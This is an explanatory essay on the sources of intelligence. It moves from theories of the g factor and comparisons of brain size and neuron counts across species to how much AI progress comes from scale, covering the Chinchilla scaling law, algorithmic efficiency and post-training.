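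Other evidence is less favourable to mutualism. If abilities start out separate and become connected as they grow, the g factor should be weaker in small children than in adults. Gilles Gignac found in 2014 that the strength of the g factor hardly changed between early childhood and old age. Supporters of mutualism can answer that much of this connection develops before children are old enough to take such tests, but that answer makes the theory harder to test.

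The failure of memory training may also count against mutualism, but only weakly, because the equation predicts a small effect. With M at 0.25, practice that raised one ability by four points would raise the other by one point at most. Both abilities would gradually return to their old levels after the practice stopped, unless the practice had also raised one of the limits.

The main difficulty for process overlap theory is the control processes themselves. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* tested whether they exist and matter for reasoning. The researchers found several control factors that were independent of one another, as the theory predicts. But these factors correlated with fluid intelligence at only about 0 to −0.22, compared with −0.36 for general processing speed. The reasoning tests had time limits, which may have favoured speed.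 Even so, the result agrees with Löffler and colleagues, who found nothing in their control tasks beyond general speed. Kovacs and Conway could still be right that tests share processes but wrong about which ones.

### Does g belong to the whole brain?

Researchers have also used brain scans to look for a single source of g. *Fluid and flexible minds* (2017) reports that people with higher fluid intelligence had more synchronized brain network activity at rest. Schirner and colleagues found no significant link between g and average synchrony in their own sample, so the effect may depend on which networks researchers measure and how.

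The neuroscientist Aron Barbey proposed in 2018 that g comes from the organization of the whole brain rather than from any one region or network. In his network neuroscience theory, he emphasizes how easily the brain can move from one pattern of activity to another. The brain uses easily reached patterns for well-practised knowledge, but new problems require less familiar ones, which depend on weak connections between distant regions.

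In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (Wilcox et al., 2026), Barbey's group tested the theory on brain scans of 831 young adults. They found that the connections that predicted g were spread over many networks. Weak, long-range connections were important, as were regions well placed to steer activity elsewhere and a layout that combines dense local wiring with short routes across the brain. These features concern how a brain is wired, so if they explain differences in g, that is evidence against the capacity claim.

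Whether the findings make g emergent depends on whether an efficient brain layout improves mental abilities or results from using them. Such a layout is a property of the whole brain that no single region has, so g might depend on something emergent in that sense. But if that one property improves every mental ability, it is a single cause of the kind Spearman proposed, and the abilities don't need to improve one another. Alternatively, years of using vocabulary and reasoning together could strengthen the connections between the regions involved, making the layout a result of mutualism. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities by scanning adults once, but they could by repeatedly scanning and testing the same children, if the results showed whether the layout changes before or after the separate abilities begin to improve one another.

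## Do larger brains explain why some species are more intelligent?

People's brains are all roughly the same size, so comparing people can't show what a large increase in capacity would do. Brain size varies far more between species. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees have no writing, mathematics or machinery.

Many theories attribute the gap between humans and other animals to a faculty that only humans evolved, such as grammar or the ability to work out what others are thinking. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, call these "silver bullet" theories and reject them. They argue that humans evolved a greater general capacity for information, which they define as the amount a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. This modern form of the capacity claim combines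 speed and storage in one quantity. They apply it only to differences between species, not between people.

### What would extra capacity do?

Other primates partly succeed at supposedly human skills, as we would expect if humans differ from them only in degree. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by watching how to open puzzle boxes that took one or two steps, but only children aged three or four learned to open one that took three. Other researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar experience of language from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood word order well enough to tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but he had trouble with requests like "Give the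 peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which required him to keep two things in mind.

Humans should also do better at simple tasks that don't involve language or social life. In an oddity task, an animal has to find food under whichever of three objects is different from the other two. Children aged three to five took an average of 203 trials to reach 90% correct, and six-year-olds took 96. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800.

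Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Someone who can remember only three items of the sequence ABAB cannot notice that AB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that generates a sequence. If the model could hold fewer than four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorize it. With more memory, the model began to find rules that also worked for longer sequences. They think that analogies, grammar and counting all need rules that span at least four items. When they had to tap a sequence of locations, baboons consistently beat chance only with three or four items, and people did so with up to six. A modest difference in memory might therefore determine which rules a species can learn.

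However, the model already had operations such as repetition and reversal built in, so it shows what memory adds to a good general method but doesn't show that memory would be enough without one. Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether a string of any length consists of some As followed by equally many Bs, because a long enough string has more As than the machine can count. But every brain has a fixed amount of memory, so the theorem doesn't distinguish humans from other animals unless the humans can use external memory, such as paper.

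The trial counts are also hard to interpret, because they measure how quickly an animal learns, which is what capacity is supposed to explain. Children may do well at the oddity task because they have played similar games or know the word "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity is hard to measure directly and that species may differ in motivation and strategy. A fair test needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on performance, and brain size is the obvious candidate.

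### Brain size and self-control

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and his colleagues, which compared 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place and then watched it being moved to another. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal made an error if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

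Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, while social group size predicted little. But most of the species were primates or other mammals, and the result depended on which ones the researchers included. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that MacLean's group found a significant link between brain size and performance in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01), but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). Brain size may still matter in other mammals, but MacLean's group found no evidence that it does.

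Birds were a bigger problem for the brain-size explanation. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched great apes despite having much smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird did well on the cylinder task. The task may also measure only a narrow ability. As *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* explains, holding back a useless movement is much less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither covers much of what people mean by intelligence.

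### Which measure of size works?

The bird results led researchers to count neurons instead of weighing brains. According to *Bird brains*, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, or in its counterpart in birds, is the best guide to a species' mental ability.

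| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 30 to 35 billion (estimated) | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | About 260 billion (estimated) | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | About 3,600 g | Not counted | 37.2 billion by one method, about 3.5 billion predicted by another |
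| Crows and parrots | Much less than an ape's | About twice as many as in a primate brain of the same size | In the forebrain, as many as or more than in some primates with much larger brains |

The elephant's total neuron count is based on an assumed 45 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, for every neuron in the cortex. The chimpanzee's count is based on an assumed ratio of about four to one, which is normal for a mammal.

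Elephants and whales have heavier brains than humans, and brain mass cannot explain why crows rival apes in intelligence. The total number of neurons better explains crows' intelligence, but elephants have three times as many neurons as humans. Humans rank first in brain size relative to body size, with brains about seven times the expected size, followed by some dolphins at more than four times. Humans also have the most cortical neurons, unless the higher estimate for pilot whales is correct, and this measure is consistent with the intelligence of both crows and elephants.

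A measure is weak evidence if researchers chose it after seeing how it ranks species. If they compare five species on five measures that are unrelated to intelligence or to one another, each measure has a one-in-five chance of putting humans first, and there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Real measures of brain size are related, which lowers that chance, but researchers can also adjust a measure to fit. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons serve sensation and movement, perhaps of the trunk, and so don't count towards cognition. This is plausible, but the group proposed it after finding the neurons.

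### How many neurons does a whale have?

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined the brains of ten pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They counted neurons in small samples of cortex and multiplied the density by the cortex's volume. The whales averaged 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human figure from the same kind of count. The researchers concluded that neuron count can't explain why humans are cognitively superior, at least to whales.

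Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, argue that such counts are far too high. The team, which includes Herculano-Houzel, ground up half of a minke whale's brain to release the cell nuclei, mixed the liquid evenly and counted the nuclei in small samples, using a stain to identify the neurons. They estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, whereas the older method gave 12.8 billion for the same species. Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) that whales, like their hoofed relatives, would have few neurons for the size of their cortex. The group's formula gives about 3.5 billion neurons for the average brain in Mortensen's sample.

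Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues blame the older method's small samples. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of only 198 neurons per whale, but a random sample of that size would typically be off by about 7%, which is too little to explain a tenfold gap. At least one of the methods must be biased, perhaps because neurons are unevenly distributed and the samples missed the sparse areas. The lower figure seems more likely because it fits the pattern in related animals, but the evidence comes from a single minke whale and no pilot whales. Herculano-Houzel also had a theory at stake and edits the journal that published the study, though she took no part in reviewing it.

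The group made its forecast before counting, so it didn't choose the measure to fit this result. However, it forecast the number of neurons in whales, not their intelligence. Mortensen and colleagues say the pilot whale's cognitive abilities are unknown. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues place large whales between monkeys and great apes mainly because of their neuron counts, so this ranking can't also be evidence that neuron counts predict intelligence.

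### Are all neurons equally useful?

Counting neurons treats them all as equivalent, which they may not be. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues note that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer sites for receiving signals than a giraffe's. Wiring also affects how quickly signals arrive, and *Evolution of the human brain* argues that a brain's layout and signal delays limit what it can do. Birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, so their signals may travel shorter distances. A crow's abilities might therefore come from the number of its neurons, its short connections or both.

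In a 2009 review, *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that large brains often do more of the same work rather than new kinds of work. A larger animal has more muscle to control and often larger sense organs, so extra neurons may give it finer movement or sharper vision without helping it solve new problems. Their main evidence came from insects. Honeybees have tiny brains, but they can learn to choose a pattern that matches one they have just seen, or one that differs from it. Cats have far more neurons than bees and still failed an oddity task, which requires picking the odd one out. The two tasks were different, so this doesn't show that bees are better at learning rules, but it suggests that a small, suitable circuit can sometimes do what a much larger brain fails to do.

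Yet very different brain layouts can support similar abilities. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* explains that birds' brains lack the layers of the mammalian cortex. Crows still match apes on several tests. Intelligence therefore doesn't depend on the mammalian brain's layout, though it may depend on features that both layouts share.

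### Is human intelligence mostly cultural?

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarizes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. He thinks comparing individual brains misses this main cause of human success. People can build an aeroplane, which no one could invent from scratch, because they inherit the work of thousands of others.

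In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues compared toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans on a wide range of tests. The toddlers did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden objects, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution from someone else. This is hard to reconcile with the capacity theory, because greater general capacity should have helped the toddlers with both kinds of problem.

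Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others needs a lot of capacity. A learner who watches someone else has to take in each step at the other person's pace, whereas an animal learning alone can repeat a step whenever it likes. They add that even apes who get at least as much teaching as a child don't reach a child's level. The bonobo's difficulty with long sentences supports this reply, and so do the puzzle-box results, since the animals could learn from others until there were three steps. But if capacity theorists can call any task humans do better "more demanding", no result will count against their theory. They need to measure how demanding each task is before comparing species on it. They could then test whether apes also fall behind on physical tasks that demand as much as the social ones.

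Culture can also increase what people can do without any change in their brains. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe with protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. The older signs could carry roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, but less than the versions that appeared within a few centuries of it. Human brains can't have evolved much in those centuries, so the later gain must have come from culture. Culture therefore explains why people today can do things that their ancestors with similar brains could not. Greater capacity might still be why humans can build up so much culture when apes can't.

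### How much can comparing species show?

Testing more species may not settle these disputes, because advanced intelligence has evolved in only a few separate lineages. Besides apes and some other primates, *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists elephants, whales and dolphins, and certain birds. Closely related species share many inherited traits, so chimpanzees and bonobos are not two independent tests of a theory. Statistical methods can account for shared ancestry without making up for the small number of lineages. The 36 species in MacLean's study therefore provide much less evidence than 36 unrelated species would.

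Possible causes of intelligence also tend to occur together. Herculano-Houzel reported in 2019 that species with more cortical neurons live longer and mature later, which gives them more time to learn. MacLean's group found that species with more varied diets did better on its tests, but a varied diet might favour a larger brain, or a larger brain might make a varied diet possible. The measures of brain size also overlap. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that innovation in birds correlates with absolute brain size, relative brain size and the number of neurons in the forebrain.

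Comparisons between species can still rule out simple theories. If elephants are less intelligent than humans, a larger brain with more neurons is not enough for greater intelligence. But comparisons can't show that extra capacity caused the human advantage, because humans also differ from other apes in childhood, diet, social life and brain wiring. To test the cause, researchers would have to increase capacity and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with an ape, but they can come much closer with artificial neural networks by training larger and smaller versions of the same design on the same data.

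## How much of AI's progress comes from more computation and larger models?

When AI researchers compare larger and smaller networks in this way, the larger ones usually do better. But AI has also progressed because researchers have changed the designs, the data and the training methods. The capacity claim is true only if computation and storage account for most of the improvement, so it matters how much each change contributed.

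### The case for scale

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton described how researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and a simpler method that could use much more computation eventually overtook them. In chess, deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which means that a method that can use more of it will win if researchers wait a little longer than a typical project lasts.

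Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows. A chess program that searches can use a faster computer to look further ahead, whereas one built from a grandmaster's rules of thumb may gain little from the extra speed. More computation isn't enough by itself, because someone still has to invent methods that can use it.

The writer Gwern Branwen went further in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He described a view in which intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences at a large enough scale. This view combines the emergence claim with the qualified capacity claim. His main evidence was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed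 it to do so. Branwen had expected the benefits of size to be fading by 100 billion parameters, but they were not.

In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compared scaling to a chemical reaction. The ingredients are larger networks, longer training and more data, and the reaction stops if one of them runs out.

### Where does the human knowledge go?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the winning methods still needed human ingenuity, but in a different place. His first example was the convolutional network, the standard design at the time for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

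Brooks also pointed out that people choose the network's design, the training procedure and the labels on the training images. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. Brooks thought a person would not make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could collect enough images to teach the network about colour, but he considered that just another way of building knowledge into it.

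Sutton and Brooks disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton accepted convolution as one of the few things worth building into a network, so they differ mainly over how much to build in and how to count the resources used. Later evidence on images favoured Sutton. Branwen reported in 2020 that large networks with a more general design were competing with the specialized ones. Brooks had a stronger case about resources. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks. If a method needs thousands of people to prepare its data, its success isn't due to computation alone.

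### A smaller model that did better

The clearest evidence that size is not enough comes from two language models that DeepMind built with about the same amount of computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models on different amounts of text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words).

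For each model they recorded the loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to size and data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28

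N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Halving the second term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data.

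Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. For each token, prediction takes the two operations per parameter described earlier, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Doubling either the parameters or the data therefore doubles the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, which they compared with DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher.

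| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Approximate training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss that always remains, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's loss includes a slightly higher penalty for limited size than Gopher's, but a much lower one for limited data. According to these constants, even a model with unlimited parameters would have a loss of 1.94 if trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, no better than Chinchilla's.

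The results matched the prediction. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training procedure slightly, so the comparison isn't exact. But more storage or compute can't explain Chinchilla's better results, because it had a quarter of Gopher's storage and used about the same training compute. The main difference was that it trained on nearly five times as much text.

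Developers had been building oversized models partly because they followed an earlier scaling law, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Under that law, developers with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Their results suggest using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

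*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that that ratio minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because a smaller model costs less to run. One recent model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### How reliable is the formula?

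The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the formula fitted the data badly. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The reported uncertainty was also implausibly small. Such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

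Later work supported the main conclusion. When Besiroglu and colleagues redid the fit, their result agreed with those of the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used to find the best balance between model size and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 under three ways of counting the parameters.

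More detailed conclusions are less certain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the same formula to 217 of the smaller training runs and got different constants, including 1.91 for E and 0.46 for the data exponent. With those constants, the formula still predicts that Chinchilla beats Gopher, but by only 0.008 instead of 0.057. It also predicts that a sufficiently large model trained on only Gopher's data would beat Chinchilla, which reverses the result about unlimited parameters. Neither set of constants is a good guide here, because the new fit used only runs with less than 1/500 of Gopher's compute. The direct comparison of the two models is much stronger evidence than either fit.

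The loss of larger models is generally hard to predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to training runs that used little compute and tested it on runs that used more. The formula fitted well when the data included the high-compute runs, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew.

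### Lower loss is not the same as higher intelligence

Loss is an average over every token, including many that take no reasoning to predict. A loss of 1.99 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 13.6%, and a loss of 1.94 to 14.4%. This small change accompanied a gain of 7.6 percentage points on MMLU, but the formula doesn't predict exam scores, and the gains were uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On a separate set of 62 tasks, it did worse on four, including mathematical induction. A better predictor of text is therefore not better at every task, though these few exceptions don't show that Chinchilla reasoned worse in general.

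The definition of intelligence matters here too. If intelligence is success across many tasks, Chinchilla was probably the more intelligent model. But Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skill, and Chinchilla needed nearly five times as much experience to get its higher scores. By his definition, the comparison doesn't show which model was more intelligent. (Brooks made a similar complaint about neural networks in general, which may need huge numbers of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful.)

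### How much can a parameter store?

A model stores information in its parameters, but the number of parameters doesn't directly show how much information it can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random sequences. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

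Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities. Specifying a token therefore takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11, or 704 bits. If a trained model predicts a sequence so well that specifying it takes only 100 more bits, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers added up the stored bits for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 10 million parameters can therefore hold about 36 million bits, or about 51,000 of these random sequences. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra computer memory did not become usable storage.

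*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels that gave about 0.78 bits per parameter, rather than 3.6. Both studies found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the amount per parameter depends on the model and what it has to memorize. Such measurements are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

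Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, which does contain patterns. When the dataset was small, the models mostly memorized it. As the dataset approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, those predictions improved quickly, and the model stored less about individual passages. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

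Branwen had proposed the same idea for arithmetic, and it resembles the earlier choice between a table of sums and a rule for carrying. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method would need, but it can't store every sum in a dataset the size of the internet, so it eventually learns the rule during training.

By a rough calculation, Gopher had enough room to memorize its training text, but Chinchilla did not. If E is 1.69, even a perfect predictor would need about 2.4 more bits to identify each token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Gopher could hold about 1.0 trillion bits, and its text contained about 0.7 trillion bits that no pattern could predict. Chinchilla could hold only 0.25 trillion, while its text contained 3.4 trillion. This difference doesn't explain Chinchilla's success, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models thousands of times smaller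 that went through their data many times. Gopher went through most of its text no more than about once, so it had little opportunity to memorize it.

More storage still helps when there is enough to learn, as the second term of the scaling law shows. But storage filled with memorized examples doesn't help a model with new cases, so the benefit of extra capacity depends on the data and on how training uses that capacity.

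### How fast have the methods improved?

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by asking how much computation a newer method needs to match an older result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network. By 2019, researchers could match its 2012 accuracy with 1/44 of the computation. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computer hardware, would have cut the cost of computation 11-fold. Together, the new methods and hardware could therefore produce the same result for about 1/484 of the original cost.

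*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from past results that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly three times more efficient each year. Researchers have since argued that the true total could be ten times lower, because the best methods tended to appear in the models that used the most computation, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

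Estimates for recent models vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared older models with newer ones that matched their abilities using less training compute. The compute required fell between 2-fold and 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable, because there were few suitable pairs of models and small gaps in time can produce absurd rates. For example, if two equally capable models come out a month apart and the newer one used a fifth of the compute, the same gain every month would amount to a 5^12-fold reduction in a year, or about 244 million-fold.

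Matching old results with less computation is also different from getting better results with the same amount. A developer who copies a known ability may be able to learn from the output of a larger model, which the first developer to reach that ability didn't have.

### Some methods only pay off at scale

All these estimates treat better methods and more computation as separate contributions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether they are separate. They started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and reversed the improvements one at a time to see how much more computation the model then needed.

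Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. If the separate gains had multiplied together, the modern model would have been 21.7 times more efficient than one of the older type. The measured figure was 7.9, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even with estimates for untested changes included, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

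They then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several scales. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The transformer's advantage grew with computation, from 7.9-fold at a level of performance that small models could reach to 29-fold at a more demanding level.

Scaling laws show how the computation saved by a better training method can grow with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is C^(−0.08) for an old method and C^(−0.10) for a new one, where C is the training compute. The new method needs only C^0.8 to match the result the old one gets with C, so it saves a factor of C^0.2. This factor grows about 2.5 times with every hundredfold increase in C.

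Gundlach and colleagues used their measured trends to estimate the gains for a model with a typical 2023 training budget, about 10^22 operations. Because the gains multiply, the easiest way to compare them is to count how many times each one doubles efficiency.

| Change since the LSTM | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
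| Other improvements, combined | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Only the first two changes have benefits that depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the doublings. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20% of the gains from better methods to the transformer, partly because it did not treat the transformer's advantage as growing with scale.

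The exact figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Gopher, and small errors in the measured trends would become large by 10^22 operations. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs for large scales than transformers. But the experiments show that the same change in method can help much more when more computation is available, at least within the range tested.

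### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

Suppose a company replaces its old training method and buys a larger computer, and its models then improve from 10 points to 60 on a test. The table shows what each combination of method and computer would have scored.

| | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 15 | 60 |

If the company buys the computer first, the computer adds 10 points and the method adds the other 40. If it changes the method first, the method adds 5 points and the computer adds 45. The method therefore gets either 80% or 10% of the credit for the same improvement. Of the 50 points, 35 appear only when the company makes both changes. The company could split those 35 points equally, but nothing about the models makes that split correct.

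The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Only the amount of computation changes during the series, with no new inventions. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become about 63% more efficient every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with model size. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

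Researchers can answer better-defined questions, such as how much a tenfold increase in computation helps a particular method, or how much a new method helps at a particular scale. By these measures, computation has clearly contributed a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, while Moore's law would give only about 1.4-fold. Most of the growth must therefore have come from spending more, training for longer or designing better chips for AI. The falling cost of computation, which Sutton emphasized, explains only part of this growth.

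### GPT-5 and the move to other kinds of training

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but did better on many useful tasks such as coding, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Previously, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend.

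Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour on particular kinds of task, often by reinforcement learning. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Newer forms of reinforcement learning then made post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The example is rough, because the saving varies between tests. Models trained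 this way also tend to use more computation when they run, so part of the cost moves from training to use.

Like GPT-5, many of the best models were not the largest of their time. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year.

The capacity claim does not easily explain this, since the better model used less training compute. But Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time, data and experience to apply the new techniques to a larger model, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of computation, and it is one of the general learning methods that Sutton favours.

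It also fits Brooks's argument that human work moves elsewhere. People have to design the problems and a reliable way to check the answers, and Epoch AI says a shortage of good training tasks could limit progress. The quality of pre-training text also matters. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of datasets in which one new collection was reportedly 10 times more efficient to train on, although most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. They also cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, whose title attributes most pre-training progress to data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and did not study reinforcement learning, so their 88% applies only to the changes they counted.

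Better data and training methods can also depend on computation. A developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's training total should include the computation used by the larger. Researchers also need computation to discover better methods, especially methods that show little benefit until they are tried at scale. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less.

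## Do new abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow?

According to the Chinchilla formula, loss falls smoothly as a model and its training data grow, but scores on particular tasks don't always improve so evenly. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of three-digit additions and one with 13 billion solved 8%, but the version with 175 billion solved 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), calls this example striking. If growth alone can add an ability that smaller models showed no sign of, that supports the capacity claim. Such an ability would also fit weak emergence, because nobody could foresee it without building the model.

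### Abilities that smaller models lacked

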